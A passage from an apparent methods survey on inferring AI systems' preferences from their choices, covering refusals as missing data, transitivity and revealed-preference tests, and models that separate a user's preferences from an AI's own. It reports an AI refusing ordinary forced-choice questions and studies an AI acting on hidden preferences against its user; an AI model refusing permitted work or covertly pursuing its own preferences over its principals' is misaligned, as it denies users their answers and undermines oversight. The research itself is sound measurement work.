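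### Refusals as missing data

An AI may refuse to choose even when the prompt requires a one-letter answer. With direct access, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3 per cent of Won and colleagues' questions, explaining that a single letter would distort its judgement or that the decision was not its to make. It never refused when accessed through Anthropic's subscription software. In another run with direct access, adding instructions typical of an AI agent reduced refusals from 85 out of 720 to none. A study that uses such instructions would therefore record an answer to every question and not show that Opus refuses some of them without those instructions.

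Leaving out refusals is harmless only if they are unrelated to what the AI would have chosen. Suppose an AI would pick x in 70 of 100 answers and y in 30, a utility difference of 0.85. If it refuses half the time regardless of which it would have picked, 35 x answers and 15 y answers remain, and the estimate is still 0.85. But if it refuses half the time when it would have picked x, perhaps because that choice looks prejudiced, and never when it would have picked y, 35 x answers and 30 y answers remain, and the estimate falls to 0.15.

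Researchers can't tell from the remaining answers which kind of refusal occurred, but they can calculate how much the refusals could matter. If an AI picks x 60 times, picks y 30 times and refuses 10 times, the estimate without the refusals is 0.69. Counting every refusal as y gives 0.41, and counting them all as x gives 0.85. These limits assume that the AI would have chosen x or y if it had answered. If it refuses because it considers refusing better, refusal is an option with its own utility, like deferring a diagnosis.

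Software that extracts answers can record refusals as choices. Won and colleagues' original program accepted any "A" or "B" anywhere in a reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 39 replies to one dilemma, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the program recorded a letter for each. Haiku therefore seemed to favour the same letter whichever order the options came in. When the researchers counted only replies that began with a letter, 13 valid answers remained and the apparent bias disappeared.

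## Checking the model against the choices

Researchers can detect many modelling errors by checking whether the fitted model would have produced choices like the ones they observed. For example, if an AI favours whichever option comes first, a logit model that ignores position will not reproduce its pattern of choices, even with the best-fitting weights.

### Simulating the AI from the fitted model

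The statistician George Box proposed a check of this kind in 1980. Box compared the data with what the model and its prior predicted before fitting, so the result depended heavily on the prior. Gelman, Meng and Stern developed a version in 1996 that uses the posterior instead. It has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the AI's answers, which gives a posterior distribution over the weights.
2. Draw one set of weights from the posterior and use it to simulate an answer to every question in the study.
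3. Calculate a chosen statistic for the simulated answers and for the real ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the real one.

If the simulated statistic is almost never as large as the real one, or almost always larger, the model cannot reproduce that feature of the data.

Suppose the AI that schedules hospital staff compares 200 pairs of schedules, once in each order. In every pair, one schedule keeps patients waiting an hour less. The AI's true weight on that hour is 2, and a position bias adds 2 to the log odds of the schedule that comes first. The AI therefore picks the better schedule 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 50 per cent of the time when it comes second. Researchers who ignore position see an average of 74 per cent and infer a weight of 1.05.

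One useful check is to count the pairs in which the AI picks the same position both times. The fitted model predicts about 77 such pairs (2 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 38 per cent of the total), but the real AI produces about 100. Fewer than 1 per cent of the simulated data sets would contain that many, so the researchers would know that something was wrong. Comparing the overall share of answers that favour the shorter wait would not reveal the problem, because fitting the weight forces the real and simulated shares to agree. Passing a check like this is weaker evidence than failing it, because the researchers use the same answers to fit the model and to test it.

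Adding a position term to the model would bring the weight back to 2, and the new model would pass the check. This model would also pass if the AI instead treated close schedules as equal and took the first one, but the weight would still be 2.

Buchanan and Foster compared the two orders for seven open-weight language models choosing between investment portfolios. They removed random noise by counting the label with the higher internal score as the choice, so a model whose utility ignores position should never choose the same position in both orders. The models never did so in the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, but they did in 14 per cent of the pairs that traded return against risk and in 42 per cent of those designed to be equal in utility. Position therefore decides some of the trade-offs that researchers use to estimate the weight on risk,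 as well as choices between closely matched portfolios.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

A model can predict choices well and still have the wrong weights. Steinhardt and Evans explain why in an essay on using IRL to learn human values. Researchers observe an agent's actions but not its values, so fitting selects for models that predict the actions, but not directly for models that get the values right.

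In one example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but small mistakes about how the tasks lead to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99 per cent. Researchers who compared the two models on accuracy would then prefer the one that is wrong about the person's values.

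A correct account of someone's goals should also predict finer details of their behavior. For example, a student preparing for an exam reads different chapters from one reading for pleasure. Researchers can reward models for predicting such details by using the log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what happened.

The log score also penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the model without the goal gives a probability of 99 per cent to what happens on each of the 99 ordinary days, but only 1 per cent to what happens on day 100. The model with the goal gives day 100 a probability of 90 per cent. Its log score is better than the other model's if it gives each ordinary day at least 95 per cent, but worse if it gives each one 94 per cent. The reply therefore works only if the better explanation is also fairly accurate about everything else.

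Steinhardt and Evans call the reply reasonable, but point to a case where it failed. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet language models built on trees predicted the next word less well than simpler ones that treated text as a sequence. A model closer to the real mechanism can therefore predict less well, though this case doesn't show how often that happens. They suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as the one for day 100. Predicting choices in new settings, which a later section covers, is a harder test for the same reason.

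### Preference cycles

Some tests can be run without fitted weights because they check whether any utility function could explain the choices. The simplest is a test for transitivity. An AI that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

A test of this kind means little if random answers would usually pass it. An AI that tosses a coin for each of the three pairs among A, B and C avoids a cycle 75 per cent of the time, because only two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. With five options there are ten pairs, and it avoids every cycle only 12 per cent of the time.

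Because a language model's answers vary, researchers need a version of transitivity for probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested two versions:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if the AI picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least half the time.
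- **The mixture model:** the AI draws a ranking at random for each answer and follows it. With up to five options, this is possible exactly when P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1 for every three options.

Fitting the mixture model and satisfying weak stochastic transitivity do not imply each other. If an AI picks A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, its choices fit the mixture model but violate weak stochastic transitivity. If it picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time, its choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but do not fit the mixture model.

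Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, language models made by Meta. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. Each pair appeared in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, giving 60,000 choices in total. For every combination of language model, gamble set and format, they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well a transitive model explains the choices with how well an unrestricted model does. They counted a Bayes factor below 0.316 as a violation of transitivity.

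Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were that low, and ten of those were against the mixture model. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave the chance of winning as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign.

Both tests are strict, since only 12 per cent of all possible combinations of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and only 5 per cent fit the mixture model. But an AI that tossed coins would pass both, because it would pick every gamble about half the time. So would an AI that always took the first gamble, since the researchers pooled the answers from the two orders. Such behaviour may partly explain why the versions without chat or instruction training never failed. To rule it out, researchers would need evidence that the choices depended on the gambles at all.

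Both versions are also weaker than the consistency rule that all the language models tested by Chawla and colleagues broke. That rule sets a higher minimum for how often A must be chosen over C.

### Choices from budgets

Economists have a more general test for choices from budgets. Suppose an AI divides a sum of money between several goods at prices the researchers vary. If it buys bundle x when it could have afforded bundle y, it reveals that it likes x at least as much as y. If y would have left money over, and more is always better, it reveals that it likes x strictly more. The choices violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference if any chain of these comparisons leads back to its starting point and includes a strict preference.

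Afriat's theorem states that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that choices that satisfy the axiom therefore cannot fail any other test that uses the same data to check whether the AI maximises such a function.

Suppose an AI has $10 to spend on food parcels and blankets for a relief agency. When a parcel costs $1 and a blanket $2, it buys 2 parcels and 4 blankets. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 parcels and 2 blankets. Each purchase would have cost only $8 at the other's prices, so the AI reveals a strict preference for each over the other, which violates the axiom.

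Afriat's efficiency index measures the size of such violations. Researchers multiply every budget by a factor e when they work out what the AI could have afforded, and find the largest e (in the limit) at which the contradictions disappear. The index is 0.8 in this example, because the AI could not have bought the other bundle with less than $8. Economists dispute whether this means the AI wasted 20 per cent of its money. The index can equal 1 even when the choices violate the axiom, if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem.

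In this example, an AI that spent a random share of its $10 on parcels would usually pass the test, violating the axiom only one time in nine. If the researchers changed the amount of money but kept the prices the same, no AI that spent the whole budget could violate it. Researchers can learn little from a high score unless they test the AI on many budgets that cross.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others had an average efficiency index above 0.997, higher than people's scores. They showed that their test was powerful enough for their purposes, but Andrews notes that it used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that richer tests would be easy to run on language models. Wen (2025) later found that giving a language model an expert role, such as economist, made it follow the axiom much less closely.

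AIs with different utility functions can all get a perfect score. An AI that always spends half its money on each good scores 1 at any prices, and so does an AI that buys only blankets. Choices that satisfy the axiom can also come from utilities that no additive formula can represent.

Echenique and Saito devised a related axiom in 2015 for choices under uncertainty, where someone divides money between claims that pay out in different events. Researchers can use it to test whether one set of beliefs and one concave utility function can together explain the choices. The test would suit AI systems well, since researchers are often unsure of both a system's beliefs and its utility function, but Andrews found no study that had applied it to language models.

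### How much a model explains, and how much it could explain

Even when some utility function fits an AI system's choices, researchers still have to work out which kind to use. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted many kinds to the choices that six small language models made between randomly generated lotteries. The functions included several standard curves for risk aversion, prospect theory (which treats gains and losses differently), and curves that are risk-averse over some amounts of money and risk-seeking over others.

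The best-fitting utility predicted 94 per cent of new choices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 83 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. For the versions without instruction training, it predicted 70 per cent for Llama and 75 per cent for Qwen. The lowest figure was 60 per cent, for a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. All six models had earlier scored as "average" on a 13-question test of risk tolerance from financial planning, so the test did not reveal these differences. The researchers warn that many studies interpret a fitted utility without first checking how well it predicts.

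They suggest that the language models with low scores follow more complicated decision rules. But an accuracy of 60 per cent could also mean that the answers are mostly random, in which case no model could predict them well. In *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (2022), Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

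The baseline is a simple rule, such as guessing at random, which is wrong half the time. Suppose a fitted utility is wrong 40 per cent of the time. If the AI gives its most common answer to a repeated question only 62 per cent of the time, no model can have an error below 38 per cent. The utility then achieves 10 of the 12 percentage points of possible improvement over the baseline, so its completeness is 83 per cent. If the AI repeats its most common answer 95 per cent of the time, completeness is 10/45, or 22 per cent, and the utility leaves out most of what determines the choices. Researchers can easily estimate the lowest possible error for a language model by asking it each question many times.

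High completeness is unimpressive if the model could have explained any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore propose a second measure, restrictiveness, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2020). They generate artificial data sets at random, subject to a basic requirement such as preferring more money to less, and fit the model to each one. Restrictiveness is the model's average error divided by the baseline's, so it is 0 if the model fits all the artificial data perfectly and 1 if it does no better than the baseline.

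A good model scores high on both completeness and restrictiveness. The Boltzmann rule with an unrestricted reward can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, so its completeness is 100 per cent and its restrictiveness is 0. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that some economic models with few parameters were very flexible, so counting parameters is a poor substitute for measuring restrictiveness. Choosing the best of many kinds of utility adds flexibility, so the 94 per cent for Llama would mean more if we knew how well the same procedure fits arbitrary choices.

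### Six axioms for investment choices

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models against six axioms before estimating the models' attitudes to risk. A score of 1 means a language model satisfied the axiom perfectly. They use "completeness" to mean whether a language model answers with one of the labels on the menu, which is unrelated to the measure above.

| Axiom | Condition for a perfect score | Lowest and highest scores |
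|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every answer is one of the labels on the menu | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally probable choices | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the more probable choice | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | After A over B and B over C, the AI favours A over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | Between a better portfolio and a worse one, the preference reverses | 1.000 for all |
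| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse portfolio leaves the odds between the others unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The tests with perfect scores are easy to pass. An AI that considered only returns or only risk would satisfy monotonicity, so passing doesn't show how an AI trades return against risk. The continuity test requires only that the AI favours some portfolios along the path and rejects others, so an AI with a sharp threshold and no constant exchange rate would also pass. Choosing by coin toss would score 0.5 for transitivity. Apart from reflexivity, the last test in the table was the hardest for most of the language models, and Gemma 4 31B's score of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds.

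Buchanan and Foster also repeated the estimation with different wordings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted weight on risk, relative to return, was 0.0091 under the main prompt and 0.0002 when the same numbers appeared in a compact layout. The fitted utility explained 89 per cent of the variation in the internal scores both times, so a researcher who had used only one of these prompts would have had no reason to suspect that the weight depended on the wording. Gemma 4 31B's weight varied much less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050 across three wordings.

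How well the utility function appears to fit also depends on which questions the researchers ask. It explained 89 to 98 per cent of the variation for the seven open-weight language models when the portfolio pairs were chosen to make the estimates precise, but only 48 to 71 per cent when the pairs were chosen at random. The estimated weights on risk changed little. A high percentage may therefore be due more to large differences between the options than to the accuracy of the utility function.

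### Job offers that no discount factor explains

A model of decisions over time makes more demanding predictions. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve and Stanford, had eight open-weight language models play an unemployed worker. Each day the worker receives a benefit and a job offer, and can either accept the job and earn its wage every day for life or wait for another offer. The prompt gave the benefit, the average and spread of the wages on offer, and the daily chance of dying.

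A worker who maximises discounted income accepts every wage above some threshold and refuses every wage below it. More patient workers have higher thresholds, so the researchers could infer a discount factor from a threshold. They first checked that the AI's choices showed a threshold. A model with one switching point had to fit the answers better than a model with a constant probability of accepting, the AI had to accept more often above that point than below it, and it had to err less than half the time on either side.

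Gemma 3, the largest of the eight, had a threshold in nearly every experiment. Mistral 7B, the smallest, accepted almost any offer, and essentially none of its behaviour fitted the model. The two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason did worse than the ordinary version.

Some clear thresholds do not correspond to any discount factor. For example, no degree of impatience can explain an AI accepting wages below the daily benefit, since the worker would be better off refusing every offer. The researchers analysed thresholds from 1,080 experiments with Gemma 3 but discount factors from only 874. For Phi 4 Reasoning, the numbers were 758 and 324.

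The discount factors that could be estimated are hard to interpret as patience. The averages were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 per day, and at 0.8 a payment ten days away is worth only 11 per cent of the same payment now. For four of the seven language models in this part of the analysis, the estimate fell as the benefit rose, although a fixed degree of patience should not depend on the benefit. A higher chance of dying should make a worker accept a lower wage, but only OLMo 2's threshold changed detectably with that chance, and it rose as the chance increased. The language models may have been following a simpler rule, such as comparing each offer with the average wage.

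Cook and colleagues found that language models seemed consistent when they divided money between themselves and another player, but less so in a more complex job-search task. They conclude that preferences become less coherent as tasks become more complex. However, part of the difference may come from how restrictive the two utility models are. The utility function for the money game has separate penalties for getting more and for getting less than the other player, and the researchers acknowledge that it could explain essentially any behaviour. The job-search model has only one unknown preference and rules out many patterns of choice.

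### Which assumptions each test can reject

Most of these tests can show that at least one of several assumptions is wrong, but not which one. In the job-search task, for example, an AI might be patient but believe that better offers are less likely than the prompt implies.

| Test | What a failure rejects | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two orders | A choice rule that ignores position | The form of utility, and the AI's beliefs |
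| Weak stochastic transitivity | One ranking whose better option wins at least half the time | The size of the weights, and whether the options affect the answers at all |
| Mixture model of transitivity | Random draws from consistent rankings | Whether there is one ranking or several |
| Generalised axiom of revealed preference | Maximising one increasing utility function without errors | Which function it is, and whether it is additive |
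| Accuracy on new choices | The fitted utility together with its choice rule, if the AI's answers are repeatable | Whether other weights and beliefs would predict as well |
| Adding a worse option | A logit rule with the same utilities on every menu | Whether the utilities are stable under other wordings |
| Job-search threshold | A fixed discount factor together with the assumed beliefs and objective | Whether the AI compares future incomes or follows a simpler rule |

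The diagnostic AI acts on a probability of 0.4 when it reports 0.2. It would still pass any test that uses only its reports and choices under the original prompt, because the false cost ratio of 4 predicts all its answers.

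## Estimating weights while allowing for errors in the model

Researchers can allow for errors that their tests miss by modeling likely mistakes, assuming less about how the AI chooses, or reporting a range of weights instead of a single set. All three methods still need assumptions, but these assumptions may be easier to defend than the ones they replace.

### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

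Abels and colleagues estimate preferences and several kinds of mistake jointly from the same choices. In their games, a language model and a scripted partner each receive ten tokens per round and choose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the partner's rule. In the public goods game, the pair gets back more than a player contributes, but the contributor gets back less. In the collective-risk game, players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little between them. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Choices in all three games can also affect an environmental score that earns no tokens.

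Apart from a constant factor, the utility function is

U = w_money × [(1 − a)X + aY] − w_gap × |X − Y| + w_env × E

Here X is the language model's own earnings, Y is its partner's earnings and E is the environmental score. The share a is the part of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. A positive w_gap means an aversion to inequality, and a negative one means a preference for it. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1.

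Five more parameters describe how these values become choices:

- the precision β of the logit rule
- the discount factor δ
- the probability ω of considering only the current round
- a tendency b to repeat or avoid the previous action
- the probability ε of a lapse, meaning a completely random choice

With eleven possible actions, the probability of each one is

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full + ω × P_one] + ε/11

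P_full is the logit probability for an agent that considers all remaining rounds, and P_one is the logit probability for an agent that considers only the current round. Both include the tendency to repeat.

Suppose two rounds of the public goods game remain, and the partner will copy the AI's contribution in the last one. Each token that a player contributes returns 0.6 tokens to that player and 0.8 to the other. If the AI contributes one more token, it loses 0.4 now and gains 0.8 in the next round, while its partner gains 0.8 now and loses 0.4 later. For an AI that cares only about money, contributing that token is worth

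−0.4 + 1.2a + δ(0.8 − 1.2a).

Contributing is worth 0.2 to a selfish AI (a = 0) with a discount factor of 0.75, and also to an AI that values both players' earnings equally (a = 0.5) and ignores the future. In the last round, however, contributing is worth −0.4 to the selfish AI and still 0.2 to the other. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two by varying the number of rounds left.

Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, with one to five rounds and varied payoffs and partners. They ran 100 of these scenarios ten times each to measure how much the choices varied. Their priors favour accurate, far-sighted play, so when either unusual preferences or mistakes could explain the data, the estimates lean towards unusual preferences.

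They acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. The model includes only the kinds of mistake they listed. If an AI had false expectations about its partner, for example, the model could misattribute the effects of those expectations to the AI's preferences.

### Recovering weights from instructions

To test the method, Abels and colleagues gave three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 24 profiles describing what to care about. One profile described an agent that cares about nothing in the game, and the other 23 had definite target weights. The correlation between the target and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. It was 0.83 for weights fitted to 15 questionnaires on sharing money and paying for environmental benefits.

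The method recovered extreme weights well. In the games, targets of −1 and 1 for inequality gave average estimates of −0.988 and 0.982. The method was worse at distinguishing intermediate weights. Targets of 1/3 and 1/2 for money gave averages of 0.471 and 0.484, so a profile meant to give money half as much weight as everything else combined looked, on average, much like one meant to give it equal weight. The correlations are still high because many of the targets were extreme.

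These tests check both whether the language models adopted the instructed weights and whether the method can recover the weights they act on. A close match is good evidence of both, but a mismatch does not show which one failed. When the profile said to care only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk game but 0.423 in the common-pool game. The language models may have partly ignored the instruction in the common-pool game, or they may have followed it but misjudged how fast the resource would recover.

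The target weights are also uncertain, because the profiles express priorities in words. One profile has target weights of one half for money and one half for the environment, but its text gives environmental consequences "particularly strong consideration", which a language model could reasonably read as more than half. Using simulated agents with known weights would test the estimation method separately from how a language model interprets the profile.

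When Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their targets and estimated only the mistakes, the model predicted choices in new scenarios less well than when they estimated both. The departures from the targets were therefore probably more than random error. Predictions also got worse when they estimated the weights but assumed nearly perfect play. However, that assumption rules out ordinary noise along with the other mistakes, and none of their benchmarks combines estimated weights with a plain logit rule. The results therefore don't show how much the parameters for planning, repetition and lapses add to a logit model.

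### Transfer between games and from questionnaires

A stricter test is transfer, or using weights fitted in one kind of decision to predict choices in another without refitting. Abels and colleagues transferred all the parameters from each game to the other two and compared the resulting model with a nearly perfect player that had the target weights. The transferred model predicted the chosen action more accurately in most cases, including every transfer to the collective-risk game, and was only slightly less accurate in the rest. It also always gave the observed choices a higher probability, but this is less impressive because the comparison player gives almost no probability to any action except the one it rates highest.

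This is encouraging, especially since the transferred model made no use of the profiles. But the researchers transferred the mistakes along with the weights, so stable habits may partly explain the success. The games are also fairly similar, with the same tokens, range of actions and kinds of partner. Each game and each profile was worded only one way, so the results don't show whether the weights would stay the same if the wording changed.

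The weights estimated from the questionnaires transferred much less well to the games. Without a profile, all three language models valued their own and the other person's money about equally in the questionnaires and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, the partner's share of the money weight was close to zero and the environmental weight was much lower. Short-sighted planning cannot fully explain the difference, because even in the last round, when there is no future to plan for, the language models earned more for themselves than the questionnaire weights predicted.

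However, the two settings may not measure the same preferences. The environmental options in the questionnaires gave tokens to a non-profit organisation or retired emission permits, while the environmental score in the games had no stated connection to a real cause. The other person in the questionnaires was a passive recipient, but in the games was an opponent or partner who also made choices. An AI with stable values could treat these cases differently.

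### Learning the behavioural model from data

Researchers who can't list an agent's mistakes in advance could try to learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to predict an agent's actions from a map and a reward function. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predictions matched the agent's behaviour.

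An agent's behaviour alone cannot reveal its rewards if the model of how it plans is unrestricted, so further assumptions are needed. One group of researchers assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, and either that its rewards are known in some of those tasks or that its planning is close to optimal. When they assumed near-optimal planning, they first trained a neural network to model the planning of a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted both the network and the estimated rewards to fit the real agent's behaviour.

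They simulated twelve agents on grids with seven rewarded squares. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a short-sighted one, two that overvalued immediate rewards, and two that misjudged how reliably their moves would work. The other six were the same agents with random errors added. The table shows how much of the maximum reward someone would earn by planning with the inferred reward. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal agent's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

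| Behavioural model | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network started near optimal, then adjusted | 86% | 89% | 64% |
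| Network with no such start | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal agent | 72% | 98% | 26% |

On average, learning the behavioural model worked better than assuming a fixed one. But the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced its accuracy. The exact planner did better than the learned networks for all six agents without noise, including the biased ones, but earned only 9 per cent for two of the noisy agents. In this experiment, ignoring noise reduced performance more than ignoring bias did.

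The network that did not start out near-optimal predicted the most moves but inferred the worst rewards. The rewards it inferred earned the same 3 per cent for every agent, so it had probably learned to imitate behaviour without using the reward. Good predictions in a new environment are so not enough to show that the inferred rewards are right. The model used by Abels and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it has a fixed utility function and only five parameters for mistakes. The exact planner's low score for predicting moves also matters less than it seems to, because a square often has several equally good moves.

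Researchers could apply the same idea to language models by learning how an AI behaves under instructed weights and then estimating its own weights from other tasks. They would have to assume that the AI adopts the instructed weights and that it makes the same mistakes when it follows its own preferences. Results from the common-pool game suggest that the first assumption can fail.

### Leaving the choice rule open

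The logit rule assumes a particular curve that turns differences in utility into choice probabilities. Semiparametric methods estimate the curve as well as the utilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, develops such methods for training language models on people's preferences, but the same model can describe an AI's choices:

P(x over y) = F( U(x) − U(y) )

F can be any curve that never falls as the difference grows. In one of Kallus's methods, adapted from econometrics, the researcher finds the best-fitting curve for each candidate utility function and keeps the candidate with the best fit.

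Suppose an AI picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 73 per cent, and A over C 80 per cent. The logit rule converts these percentages into utility differences of 1, 1 and 1.4, which is impossible because the first two must add up to the third. If we instead assume only that the curve relating utility differences to choice probabilities is strictly rising, the two equal percentages still imply equal differences, so the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. The 80 per cent can then be used to estimate the curve's shape. Kallus proves that if there are at least three options and the comparisons are varied enough, such data determine the utilities up to their scale and an added constant.

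A semiparametric method could correct the distortion from averaging an AI's choices over both presentation orders. The averaged choice probability still rises with the true difference in utility, so estimating the curve that relates them could recover the weights in the right proportions.

However, a semiparametric method must apply the same curve to every question, so it would make the same mistake as the logit model for the hospital scheduler that was noisier on questions about waiting than about overtime. The maximum score method, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975, avoids this mistake by assuming only that the AI picks the better option more than half the time. With this method, we could infer only that the scheduler prefers less waiting and less overtime from those questions. Halving the error also takes about eight times as many answers, instead of the usual four.

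Under weaker assumptions, an AI's choices generally reveal more about how it ranks the options than about how strongly it prefers one to another. *Preference Identification* (2018) shows that, under fairly general conditions, estimated rankings converge to the true ranking as choices accumulate, but estimated utilities are not guaranteed to converge to the true utilities.

Some choice rules are so flexible that an AI's choices cannot determine even a simple cost ratio. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* includes a near-rational agent that gives up some expected utility to stay close to a default policy, much as common training methods keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself. Suppose a diagnostic AI has costs of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a missed case. With a noise scale of 1, its log odds of answering "ill" are 5p − 1 when the probability of illness is p. Another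 AI has a cost of 2.5 for both mistakes, but its default is to answer "ill" 82 per cent of the time, which adds 1.5 to the log odds. Its log odds are therefore 5p − 2.5 + 1.5, or 5p − 1. The two AIs behave identically at every probability, although one has a cost ratio of 4 and the other a ratio of 1.

The same default matters less if the AI switches more sharply. If the researchers infer costs of 10 and 40 for such an AI, the true costs are 11.5 and 38.5, so the true ratio is 3.3 instead of 4.

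### Separating the AI's preferences from its user's

When an AI chooses for a user, its choices may reflect both the user's preferences and its own. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models them as a mixture:

P(x from menu S) = α × u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/v(S)

Here u represents the user's preferences and v the AI's own, and u(S) and v(S) are their sums over the menu S. The AI follows the user's preferences with probability α, which Suleymanov calls compliance, and its own otherwise. In both cases it chooses by a Luce rule, which is the logit rule with u or v equal to the exponential of utility.

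*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates Duncan Luce's 1959 theorem. If every option has some chance of being chosen, choices follow the Luce rule exactly when the odds between any two options are the same on every menu that includes both. When choices come from a mixture of two different Luce rules, these odds change across at least some menus, and Suleymanov uses the changes to separate the two sets of preferences.

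In one of Suleymanov's examples, an AI appears indifferent between three options:

| | Picks x from all three | Picks y from all three | Picks z from all three | Picks x when only x and y are available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 |
| AI, choosing for the user | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 |
| AI's own preferences, as inferred | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Write P for the AI's probabilities and H for the user's, with the subscript 3 for the full menu and 2 for the menu of x and y. The calculation uses two quantities:

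Δ = P₃(x)P₂(y) − P₃(y)P₂(x) = 1/45

Φ = [P₃(x)H₂(y) − P₃(y)H₂(x)] + [H₃(x)P₂(y) − H₃(y)P₂(x)] = 2/45

Δ measures how much the AI's odds change between the menus. Φ is the corresponding comparison between the AI's choices and the user's. Compliance is Δ/Φ, which is 1/2 here. Subtracting the user's half of the mixture leaves the AI's own preferences, which rank the options in the opposite order to the user's. A single logit model fitted to the full menu would have suggested that the AI had no preference.

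If researchers can observe both the user's choices and the AI's, and the two differ, the model determines α, u and v, apart from the scale of u and v. If the choices are the same, the AI may share the user's preferences or may comply completely. This distinction matters because a fully compliant AI with opposite preferences could do a lot of harm if its compliance fell slightly.

When researchers see only the AI's choices, they need at least four options and a change in the odds between menus. Except in special cases, they can then recover both sets of preferences but can't tell which belongs to the user. They also can't distinguish a compliance of 3/4 from 1/4 unless they assume either that the AI mostly follows the user or that it mostly doesn't.

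Suleymanov's results are theoretical, and real data would raise two difficulties. First, the estimate depends on small differences. In the example, x accounts for 50 per cent of the choices between x and y on the full menu, and 46.7 per cent when z is absent. Researchers would need over 2,000 answers to each menu before this difference was twice its standard error. Second, the odds can change for reasons unrelated to a second set of preferences. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between two others, and researchers using the mixture model could mistake such an effect for a hidden preference. They can check for this when the user's choices are available, because every set of menus from which α can be calculated should give the same value.

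### Averaging and tempering

Researchers using Bayesian methods can avoid relying on one set of assumptions by averaging over several. Abels and colleagues do this within a single model by averaging their estimates of the weights over all plausible values of the five parameters for mistakes. If limited planning and low concern for the partner explain the choices about equally well, the estimates of the weights become less certain.

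Averaging is less useful when the models predict the same behaviour. The diagnostic AI's choices fit a cost ratio of 4 if it acts on the probability it reports, and 1.5 if it acts on twice that probability. If researchers first give these two models equal odds, further diagnoses under the same prompt will not change those odds. The average ratio of 2.75 comes from the researchers' prior and is wrong under both models.

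A tempered posterior reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power η below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 0.5, each answer counts as half an answer, so in large samples the posterior variance doubles. That would fully correct the overly narrow interval in the earlier example, where V was twice H. But the interval would still shrink around the pseudo-true value as answers accumulated. For the diagnostic AI, it would eventually exclude a true ratio of 1.5.

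Abels and colleagues also raise parts of the likelihood to different powers when they fit the questionnaires, but they do so to keep questionnaires with many items from dominating the results. Their powers add up to the number of answers, so the data keep the same total influence.

### A range of cost ratios

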